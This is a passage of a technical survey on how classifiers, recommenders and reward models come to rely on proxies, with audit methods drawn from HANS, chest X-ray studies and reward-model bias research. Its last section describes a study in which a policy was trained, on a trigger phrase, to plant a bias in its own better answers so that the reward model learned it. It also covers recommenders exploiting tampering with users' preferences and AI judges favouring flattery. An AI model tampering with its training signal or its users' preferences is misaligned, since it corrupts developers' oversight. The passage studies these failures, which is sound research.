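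A random feed, which Carroll and colleagues used as their neutral baseline, is harder to interpret outside a simulation. The field experiment *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) replaced some users' personalised recommendations with ones based on random preference weights. Because these weights did not resemble anybody's tastes, those users saw posts that were less popular than the ones the control group saw. A difference between the groups may therefore reflect duller posts as well as the absence of personalisation.

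### From a diagram to a trained system

An incentive in a diagram does not show that any trained system acts on it, as Everitt and colleagues accept. An arrow means that one thing *can* depend on another, but the actual dependence may be nil, so they say that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly distinguishes an agent's intention, which concerns the reasons it chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from control. Trained systems are often far from optimal, and the ordinary learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests did not act on the incentive they had.

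The objection is right about what a diagram proves, but that doesn't justify ignoring the diagram. The same learners began to fail when the researchers changed the training method and kept the task and reward the same. A developer who had concluded from the first result that the incentive was harmless would have been wrong after that change. Something similar could plausibly happen on a platform that trains only short-sighted recommenders but keeps whichever version has the best engagement after several months, because choosing between versions adds an outer layer of selection.

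Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. Developers can test for this in a simulator by running the training both ways and comparing the policies. They cannot remove this effect with real users, and none of the field experiments above included this comparison. Researchers have more direct ways to test language models that learn from user feedback, because they can control what the simulated user believes and how she rates each answer.

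## Finding out whether a predictor relies on a proxy in its inputs

A classifier trained on a fixed file of labels cannot manipulate the source of those labels, but it can still rely on a proxy, as Hans did. Its developers will see good test results until the proxy no longer correlates with the intended feature, which may not happen until the system is in use.

Developers can catch reliance on a proxy earlier by comparing subgroups, collecting data from a new site, editing inputs or mapping which parts of an input affected the output. To choose among these tests, they need some idea of which proxies a learner is likely to use.

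### Why training favours proxies

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. The classifier can lower its loss by using anything in the input that helps predict the label. Once it has learned a proxy that gives the right answer in most cases, learning the intended feature as well would lower the loss only slightly, so there is little pressure to learn it.

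*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* traces proxies to two sources. Some correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water. Others come from how someone collected the data. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures, it predicts the label perfectly in that dataset and probably nowhere else. Testing a classifier on another photographer's pictures would show whether it relies on the signature, but not whether it relies on the water.

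A neural network's reliance on a feature depends on how simple the feature is, as well as how well it predicts the label. Networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reviews the evidence for this *simplicity bias*. People often consider the bias a virtue because simple rules tend to carry over to new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) shows how extreme it can be. In one of its datasets, a single straight cut along one feature separates the two classes, while along several other features the classes alternate in five bands. After training, the researchers scrambled either the simple feature or the complex ones and measured the *AUC*, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a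 perfect ranking.

Scrambling the complex features left the AUC at 1.0, but scrambling the simple feature lowered it to 0.5, so the networks did not use the complex features even when the simple one was scrambled. The result held for three kinds of network, and adding more complex features did not help. The datasets are artificial, partly because a "feature" is hard to define in natural data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

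Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label (its *predictivity*) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its *availability*). In their artificial data, the intended feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and a shortcut did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its contribution to the input, roughly as an object becomes more prominent when it fills more of a picture. They then compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data, because even an optimal classifier makes some use of a second informative feature.

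When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and linear models were relatively free of it. A standard image network showed the same bias with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, favouring the larger shape's colour even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why classifiers often rely on them.

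According to the theory, a simplified two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures its predictivity. Since $\mu$ is about 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, the 85% feature dominates once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. The derivation assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the network's behaviour, so the exact threshold shouldn't be applied to real systems.

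Watching which features a network learns first may reveal some proxies, but it can miss others. On the waterbird data, the measure of availability in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) detected a shortcut that the network learned faster than the true label, but missed another shortcut that the network learned more slowly.

### When the proxy is the better guide

A perfectly rational learner can also end up relying on a proxy. Suppose there are two equally common classes. The intended feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training cases and the proxy in 95%, and the two err independently once the label is given. The best predictor weighs each feature by its log-odds:

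$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.20$$

When the features conflict, the proxy has the larger weight, so the best predictor gives the proxy's answer every time.

| Predictor | Training conditions | Only cases where the proxy misleads | Proxy becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the proxy | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Follows the intended feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |

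The features conflict in 14% of training cases. The proxy is right in 9.5% and the intended feature in the other 4.5%, so the proxy is right about twice as often. The learner therefore makes the best use of its training data by following the proxy in these cases. The proxy would also be the more accurate choice on ordinary test data from the same source.

The intended feature still affects the predictor's confidence. The predictor gives its answer a probability of 99.4% when the two features agree and 68% when they conflict. Somebody who looked only at the final answers would conclude that the predictor ignored the intended feature, so it helps to record probabilities as well.

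Reliance on a proxy also depends on what else is in the input. If we add another intended feature that is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the others, the two intended features have a combined weight of 4.39 and can outweigh the proxy. The best predictor is now right 98% of the time in training and 81% of the time where the proxy misleads.

### Accuracy by subgroup

The easiest test uses data that developers already have. They group the test cases by whether the proxy points to the right answer, then compute the accuracy for each group. In the two-feature example, the predictor's overall accuracy is 95%, but it is 100% on cases where the proxy is right and 0% on cases where it is wrong.

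*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduces HANS, a test set built on this principle. It covers *natural language inference*, in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences entails the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or just by noticing that the second sentence reuses words from the first. "The actor was paid by the judge" has the same overlap but does not entail "The actor paid the judge".

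Overlap was a good proxy in MNLI, the crowdsourced dataset the models were trained on. When the first sentence contained all the words of the second, the correct label was "entailment" in 2,158 cases and something else in 261, so a model that assumed entailment in these cases would be right 89% of the time. Two narrower rules, that a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of itself and that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, were each right about 95% of the time. The 261 exceptions were weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 of them only the first sentence contained a negation, and a model could learn a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule.

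HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that had scored well on MNLI, including BERT, then among the best language models. All four were almost always right when the rules gave the right answer, but when the rules gave the wrong answer, the models were right less than 10% of the time in most cases. BERT did better on a few kinds of sentence, getting 49% right on pairs such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned", and 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on pairs where the only change was that the subject and object swapped places.

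A score far below 50% is stronger evidence that a model relies on a proxy than a score near 50%, because difficult sentences alone would only reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. McCoy and colleagues also gave part of HANS to people. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and linguists 97%, so some sentences are hard. But the crowdworkers' accuracy was almost the same when the right answer was "entailment" (75%) as when it was not (77%), so their mistakes did not follow the overlap rule.

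The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 extra examples built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI. Most models did very well. The main exception was a model that had no information about word order, so it could not have solved some of the cases. This suggests that the original failure came largely from the training data, but that the structure of the models mattered too. Before the retraining, a model that used parse trees had done better on some of the misleading sentences than two others trained on the same data.

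A subgroup comparison needs cases in which the proxy misleads, which a dataset may not contain, and someone has to think of the proxy first. *UNMASK* (2026) tries to automate the search for proxies in text. A BERT model scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and only 9.5% on HANS pairs with misleading word overlap. A simple search for single words that go with a label, followed by training that discounts them, raised the score on those pairs to about 40%. UNMASK also searches for combinations, such as the relative length of the two sentences, and reached 54%. Its results varied by about 19 points between runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

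A gap in accuracy between subgroups can also overstate the problem. Hermann and colleagues varied how well the background predicted the type of bird, then compared accuracy on pictures where bird and background agreed with accuracy on pictures where they conflicted. Even an optimal classifier did worse on the conflicting pictures, because it makes sense to use an informative background when the bird is unclear. The trained network's gap was much larger, and only the excess over the optimal classifier's gap shows a bias in the learner. Designers who want the background to have no influence will still object to the whole gap.

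### Data from a new site

If developers can't identify the proxy, they can test the system on data that somebody else collected, because a proxy that works in one hospital's or photographer's data may not work in another's.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested how well a patient's hospital predicts a pneumonia label, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's patient network. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking patients by hospital alone therefore gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

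A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana. Within each hospital, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on NIH patients, while networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own hospital's patients. So the joint network was no better than the single-hospital networks at telling sick from healthy patients within a hospital. Its high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart, and comparing scores within each hospital would have shown this without any data from Indiana.

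Another network correctly identified which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. This showed only that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, so Zech and colleagues also tested whether pneumonia networks would use it. They drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the way those cases were split between the hospitals varied from group to group.

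| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks scored on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training data, but each imbalanced group scored worse in Indiana than the balanced one. Because the researchers changed only the split, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a proxy. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, which makes the ranges around those scores wide.

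Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately from chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so a network could classify the images correctly just by recognizing their source. A subgroup comparison was impossible because the negative source contained no positive images. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. They also built a seemingly fairer dataset in which both positive and negative images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

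In both cases, DeGrave and colleagues found an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. On images from the other dataset, the AUC fell to 0.76 for one set of networks and 0.70 for the other, losing roughly half of the performance above chance. Using a single region had not removed the problem. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, likewise found that COVID-19 models had high accuracy on sources they had seen and poor accuracy on unseen ones.

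A drop at a new site can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Smaller networks showed the same drop, so excess complexity did not explain it. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the images from papers might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish images, which could be labeled positive on the basis of a laboratory test alone.

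A good score at a new site is harder to interpret, because some proxies work across sites. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and work well in every hospital that treats the condition, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, it can raise the score at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. They may well be right, but showing that a network can recognise sex doesn't measure how much a COVID-19 classifier uses it.

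### Editing one feature at a time

Editing an input is a more direct test. Developers change one feature, leave everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. This answers the first section's questions about the intended feature and the proxy, even if the two always vary together in the data.

Radiographers place small letters or tokens in an image to mark the patient's left or right side, and the style of these markers differed between the positive and negative collections. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. For the negative image, the network's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log-odds, or from about one chance in a million of COVID-19 to about an even chance. For the positive image, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the network still gave a probability of almost 99%, so other features must have been enough to support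 the diagnosis.

Any edit might change a network's output simply because it makes the picture look unnatural. To control for this, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a much larger effect than the patches usually did. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. This too raised the network's estimate of COVID-19 by more than random patches did. These results come from single images or pairs, so they show that the markers and positioning could sway the network, but not by how much on average.

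Edits can also test whether a model uses the intended feature. Swapping "the judge" and "the actor" in a HANS sentence reverses its meaning without changing the word overlap. A model that relies on meaning should change its answer, but BERT did not.

Editing inputs tests only for proxies that people have thought of. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could serve as a proxy for it within one hospital. The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer and that the hospital stored those images with black and white inverted.

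DeGrave and colleagues made the search more systematic by training an image generator, a *generative adversarial network*, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of disease, but it also often added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class. The altered features therefore included most of what the classifiers used, but because the generator changed so many at once, the experiment could not show which of them mattered.

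### Attribution maps

An *attribution map*, or saliency map, colours each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method that gradually blends a reference image into the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel during the blending. Their maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers. In some images, the most strongly highlighted areas were the bottom corners or the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to assess COVID-19.

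Maps are good at suggesting proxies that nobody had listed but worse at ruling proxies out, because they show where the useful information was but not what it was. A highlighted lung could mean that the network detected disease there, or that it detected how the hospital compresses its images, since compression affects the lungs as much as the rest of the image. DeGrave and colleagues point out that their method is mathematically guaranteed to assign importance to the pixels that matter, but this doesn't establish what the network detected in those pixels.

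Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 35.7 of them were each enough on their own for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. A metal token in the corner was especially influential, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital. When a proxy is spread over most of the picture like this, a map of influential regions can't isolate it to one suspicious spot.

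DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use, while Zech and colleagues describe heat maps as inexact. Both positions are reasonable if developers use heat maps to choose edits and base their conclusions on the edits. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers chose the swaps after the maps highlighted markers and shoulders.

### What recent studies find

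Newer training methods and larger models have not eliminated the problem. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested image classifiers on waterbirds, on ordinary objects with a different colour tint for each class, and on a skewed set of faces. On the faces, attribution maps for conventionally trained classifiers centred on hair colour. Classifiers that also learned from text did better on the faces and birds, and their maps shifted to the face and the bird. These datasets contain strong proxies by design, so the results show that current training methods can still produce classifiers that rely on proxies, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary datasets.

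A natural test for models that take both pictures and text is to remove the picture. *Chimera* (2025) did this with 15 open models from seven families that answer questions about diagrams. Some models identified what was in a diagram about as well without seeing it, apparently by using patterns in the wording of the question. The paper calls this the Clever Hans shortcut and judges it the most severe of three shortcuts. The other two were recall of background knowledge, which had a moderate effect on the more knowledge-heavy questions, and memory of pictures from training, which had a slight effect.

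Removing the picture shows that the questions give away their answers. It doesn't quite show that a model ignores the picture when it has one, since the model could use the picture and rely on the wording only when it has to. To test this, researchers have to keep the picture but change it so that it conflicts with the wording. *PragMatch* (2026), a review of this work, therefore favours changing individual cues as well as removing a whole picture or text. It also raises the concern that a model may respond to a cue's presence rather than its meaning.

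Word overlap still matters in language models, though the recent evidence is less direct than HANS. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large open model, scored highest on the figurative-language datasets whose paired sentences shared the most words. Overlap may explain the scores, but the datasets could differ in other ways, and nobody varied overlap alone. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI and then tested them on HANS. Adding a written principle for the task to the training improved their accuracy, mostly on pairs with no entailment. BERT failed on those pairs, so ordinary training on a small dataset had probably left the newer models still relying partly on word overlap.

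The models in these studies are small classifiers or open models, several from 2025 or earlier, so the results are poor evidence about how often the strongest systems of 2026 rely on such proxies. The same tests can be used on those systems, since they only require changing the input, such as by removing a picture or swapping two words, and seeing the model's answers.

### Whether such features are errors at all

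*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) challenges the view taken so far, that proxies are mistakes, for one important group of features. An *adversarial example* is an input with a tiny deliberate change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes alter features that really do predict the label, whereas many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as a sign that networks pick up meaningless quirks.

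They treat a feature as a function $f$ of the input $x$, with a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. A tiger's stripes are robust in this sense, but a faint texture that is correlated with tigers may not be.

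To test this idea, researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, and changed each one slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class. They then relabelled the photograph with that class. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now have the label "frog", so the entire training set looked mislabelled to a person. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, a new network trained on these pictures was right on 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

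One possible flaw was that some visible features might also have shifted towards the new class. In another version, the researchers moved each class to a fixed alternative, so that all dogs became frogs, for instance. A network that learned from the visible features would call real dogs frogs and do very badly, but the new network was still right 43.7% of the time.

Several researchers replied in a discussion in *Distill* later that year. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh found that some robust information had leaked into the version with random labels, but much less into the version with fixed ones. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace described the result as part of a wider pattern, in which a new network can learn something useful from only an old network's mistakes because the wrong labels carry information about what the old network had learned. This makes the result less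 specific to adversarial examples, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the information is real.

Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, limits the claim the most. He constructed adversarial changes that fooled one network but did not transfer to similar ones. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these changes, the new network learned essentially nothing about real photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a particular network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds can exist, so their title overstates what the experiment established.

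In another reply, Gilmer and Hendrycks objected to the field's narrow focus on tiny adversarial changes. Networks use any feature that helps, including fine patterns that people cannot see, and this can also make them fail under ordinary conditions such as fog or blur. Training a network to resist tiny adversarial changes can even make it perform worse in fog.

The experiment shows that many of these features are useful for prediction. A network that uses them is fitting the recorded signal correctly, which may be acceptable if the designers want only accurate labels on similar photographs. But the same features are proxies if the designers want the network to use what people can see, or to work when somebody is trying to fool it. A hospital's marker on an X-ray can stop being predictive at the next hospital, whereas a non-robust feature may keep predicting well in new photographs from many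 sources. The network could therefore do well in a test at a new site, and only a deliberate edit to the images would reveal which features it was using.

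## Checking preference data and reward models for proxies

A reward model can rely on proxies just as an image classifier can, but the damage may be greater because developers then use it to train a policy. For example, if the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, the policy learns to pad its answers.

### What a comparison leaves out

Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that one answer beats the other:

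$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. Developers fit the scores by minimising a loss over all the pairs of a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

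$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

A pair adds 0.13 to the average if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two.

In the example of the user who wants to treat her cold with antibiotics, an annotator compares a long, correct answer with a short, wrong one and chooses the first. A reward model could give two points for correctness, two points for length, or one point for each. In all three cases the chosen answer scores two points higher, so the loss is the same. The dataset records the annotator's choice but not her reason for it.

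Training tends to reward both features. If the score is a weighted sum of features $f_k$, and $P$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's choice, then one step of training on a pair changes the weight of each feature in proportion to

$$(1-P)\,\big(f_k(y_w) - f_k(y_l)\big)$$

Any feature that is stronger in the chosen answer gains weight, whether or not the annotator noticed it. A real reward model is a large neural network rather than a sum of a few named features, but its loss contains no more information about why the annotator chose an answer. More comparisons help the model distinguish correctness from length only if some of them pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one.

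*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats this as shortcut learning, with features such as length, tone and flattery as the shortcuts. In its tests, the scores of a conventionally trained reward model correlated strongly with length and to some extent with tone and sycophancy. But longer answers may really be better, so a correlation like this is a reason to investigate further and doesn't prove that the model relies on a shortcut.

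### How to audit a reward model

An audit can proceed in three steps:

1. Count how often each suspected feature appears in the chosen answers and in the rejected ones.
2. Write matched pairs of answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible, and have the reward model score both.
3. Ask people to judge the same matched pairs, to find out whether the reward model likes the feature more than they do.

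Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied all three steps to length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They began with 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public collection used to train many of the best open reward models. A comparison can show a preference for a feature only if one answer has it and the other lacks it. In such pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time.

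These counts show that a reward model could learn to use the feature, but not that annotators like lists, since the answers with lists may have been better in other ways. In the second step, a language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it again. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that traces of the rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

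The third step matters because a reward model's strong preference for a feature is a fault only where people don't share it. The models favored lists more strongly than wordiness, choosing the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. But people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

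Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On the matched pairs, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features (an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favored them (+0.36).

Sycophancy was an exception, because the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. But general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who replace human annotators with an AI judge may therefore add a bias that the annotators did not have.

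The pairs are not perfectly matched. In one published example, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version recommends 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol, so a model that prefers it may be rewarding the extra information rather than the length. The rewrites can also be exaggerated. The jargon example says exercise facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis", and people who reject that may still like an ordinary amount of technical vocabulary. Disagreement on everyday answers could well be lower than 39.4%.

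### Length is hard to separate from substance

Length is the proxy that researchers have studied most. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones across preference datasets, and that RLHF turns a slight skew in the data into a large one. (How large depends on the covariance between length and reward among the policy's answers.)

Preference data doesn't always favor longer answers. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets for reward models that judge answers about images. The chosen answer was the longer one in 67.8% of pairs in the first dataset, 59.8% in the second and 31.5% in the third, POVID. A reward model could learn from POVID that shorter answers are better.

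Li and colleagues also trained reward models on the text alone. On new pairs from the same dataset, these models were right 85 to 99.5% of the time, almost as often as models that also had the images. Balancing the test pairs for length lowered their accuracy only slightly, so the text must have contained proxies other than length. The researchers found a likely one in POVID, whose makers produced the rejected answers by inserting false details into good ones. Those details were often irrelevant to the question, so a model could learn to penalise irrelevant detail without checking the answer against the image.

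A reward model that lacks the information it needs is useful in an audit because it can reveal that proxies exist before anyone has named them. Li and colleagues found that the errors of one such model, which saw only text, also predicted where full reward models would fail. On datasets they weren't trained on, the full models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right.

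Human judges are harder to test. The answers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) had three grades of quality, and in all 30 tasks the best grade was the longest on average and the lowest was the shortest. The researchers regenerated answers so that the better ones were shorter, then brought back the same annotators to judge the pairs again. This still could not isolate a bias towards length, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an answer to fit a word count can alter its quality.

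Medical answers provide a clearer warning because preferences can be compared with other ratings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer than the rejected ones, and that preference conflicted with separate ratings of the qualities that matter for patient safety.

Developers can't solve this by treating all length as a fault. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two ways of removing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer. The audit has to count only *unwarranted* length, which takes judgement. *BiasReducer* (2026) instructs an AI auditor to mark an answer as verbose only if it is much longer than the request warrants, and to mark agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim is wrong or unsupported.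 *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead counts characters and paragraph breaks. Those counts are reproducible but can't distinguish a padded answer from a thorough one. Using both methods is sensible, since the AI auditor may have the same bias towards flattery as the judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

A hand-written list of proxies will leave some out. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases in even the strongest reward models it tested, including towards overconfidence and the writing style of particular models. Developers often build a reward model and a policy from the same base model. If the reward model favours the base model's style, it inflates the policy's scores regardless of the quality of the answers.

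### Estimating many features at once

Matched pairs test one feature at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimated the effect of many features together, using the 160,800 pairs in a public dataset from Anthropic, the company behind Claude. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the dataset was supposed to teach. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted a regression to the rewards:

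$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t(\tau)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha_i$ accounts for whatever the two texts in pair $i$ share, mainly the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the *feature imprint*, the difference in score associated with the feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues compared a reward model trained on this dataset with an earlier version that had not been trained on it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had therefore moved the model in the right direction, but the model still rewarded eloquence. Rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, so 0.81 is a modest bonus, but it is enough to decide a close comparison.

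Even after training, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs. These disagreements are not all evidence of proxies. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator in 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model did, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Some of the labels in the second group were probably careless or arbitrary, although the three language models could also share a mistake. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo found no difference between the answers on the target features.

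A coefficient is weaker evidence than a matched pair because unlabelled features can affect it, so the researchers also had a language model change the tone of 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new disagreement rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, but they suggest that tone itself influenced the score.

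A reward model can also pass a check for correlations with spurious features and still rank answers badly. Ye and colleagues trained one with a penalty for any such correlation, and its reward's correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to nearly zero. On the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, a test set with subtle differences of style and content, it chose the better answer 46.9% of the time. A comparable Skywork reward model scored 46.6%, and guessing would give 50%.

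### A bias planted in the better answers

Developers usually collect comparisons of answers that the policy wrote, so a proxy can originate in the policy. In *Alignment Tampering* (ICML 2026), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee tested how far this could go by deliberately building a policy whose better answers carried a bias.

The bias involved the word "AI". The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write accurate, safe answers that used the word in nearly every sentence, and unhelpful, harmful answers that never used it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to produce both kinds when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". After training, it gave biased answers to 42.4% of prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of prompts without it.

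The next step was ordinary RLHF. The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom answers became the chosen and rejected ones. Only the chosen answer was biased in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer was biased in 0.12%.

When GPT-4.1 compared matched pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings learned the opposite preference. It scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of matched pairs, and its average scores were 5.84 for answers with the word and 5.23 for answers without it.

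The researchers optimised the policy in three ways:

- *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, here maximising the reward model's score.
- *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.
- *Best-of-16* selection leaves the policy unchanged, draws 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward.

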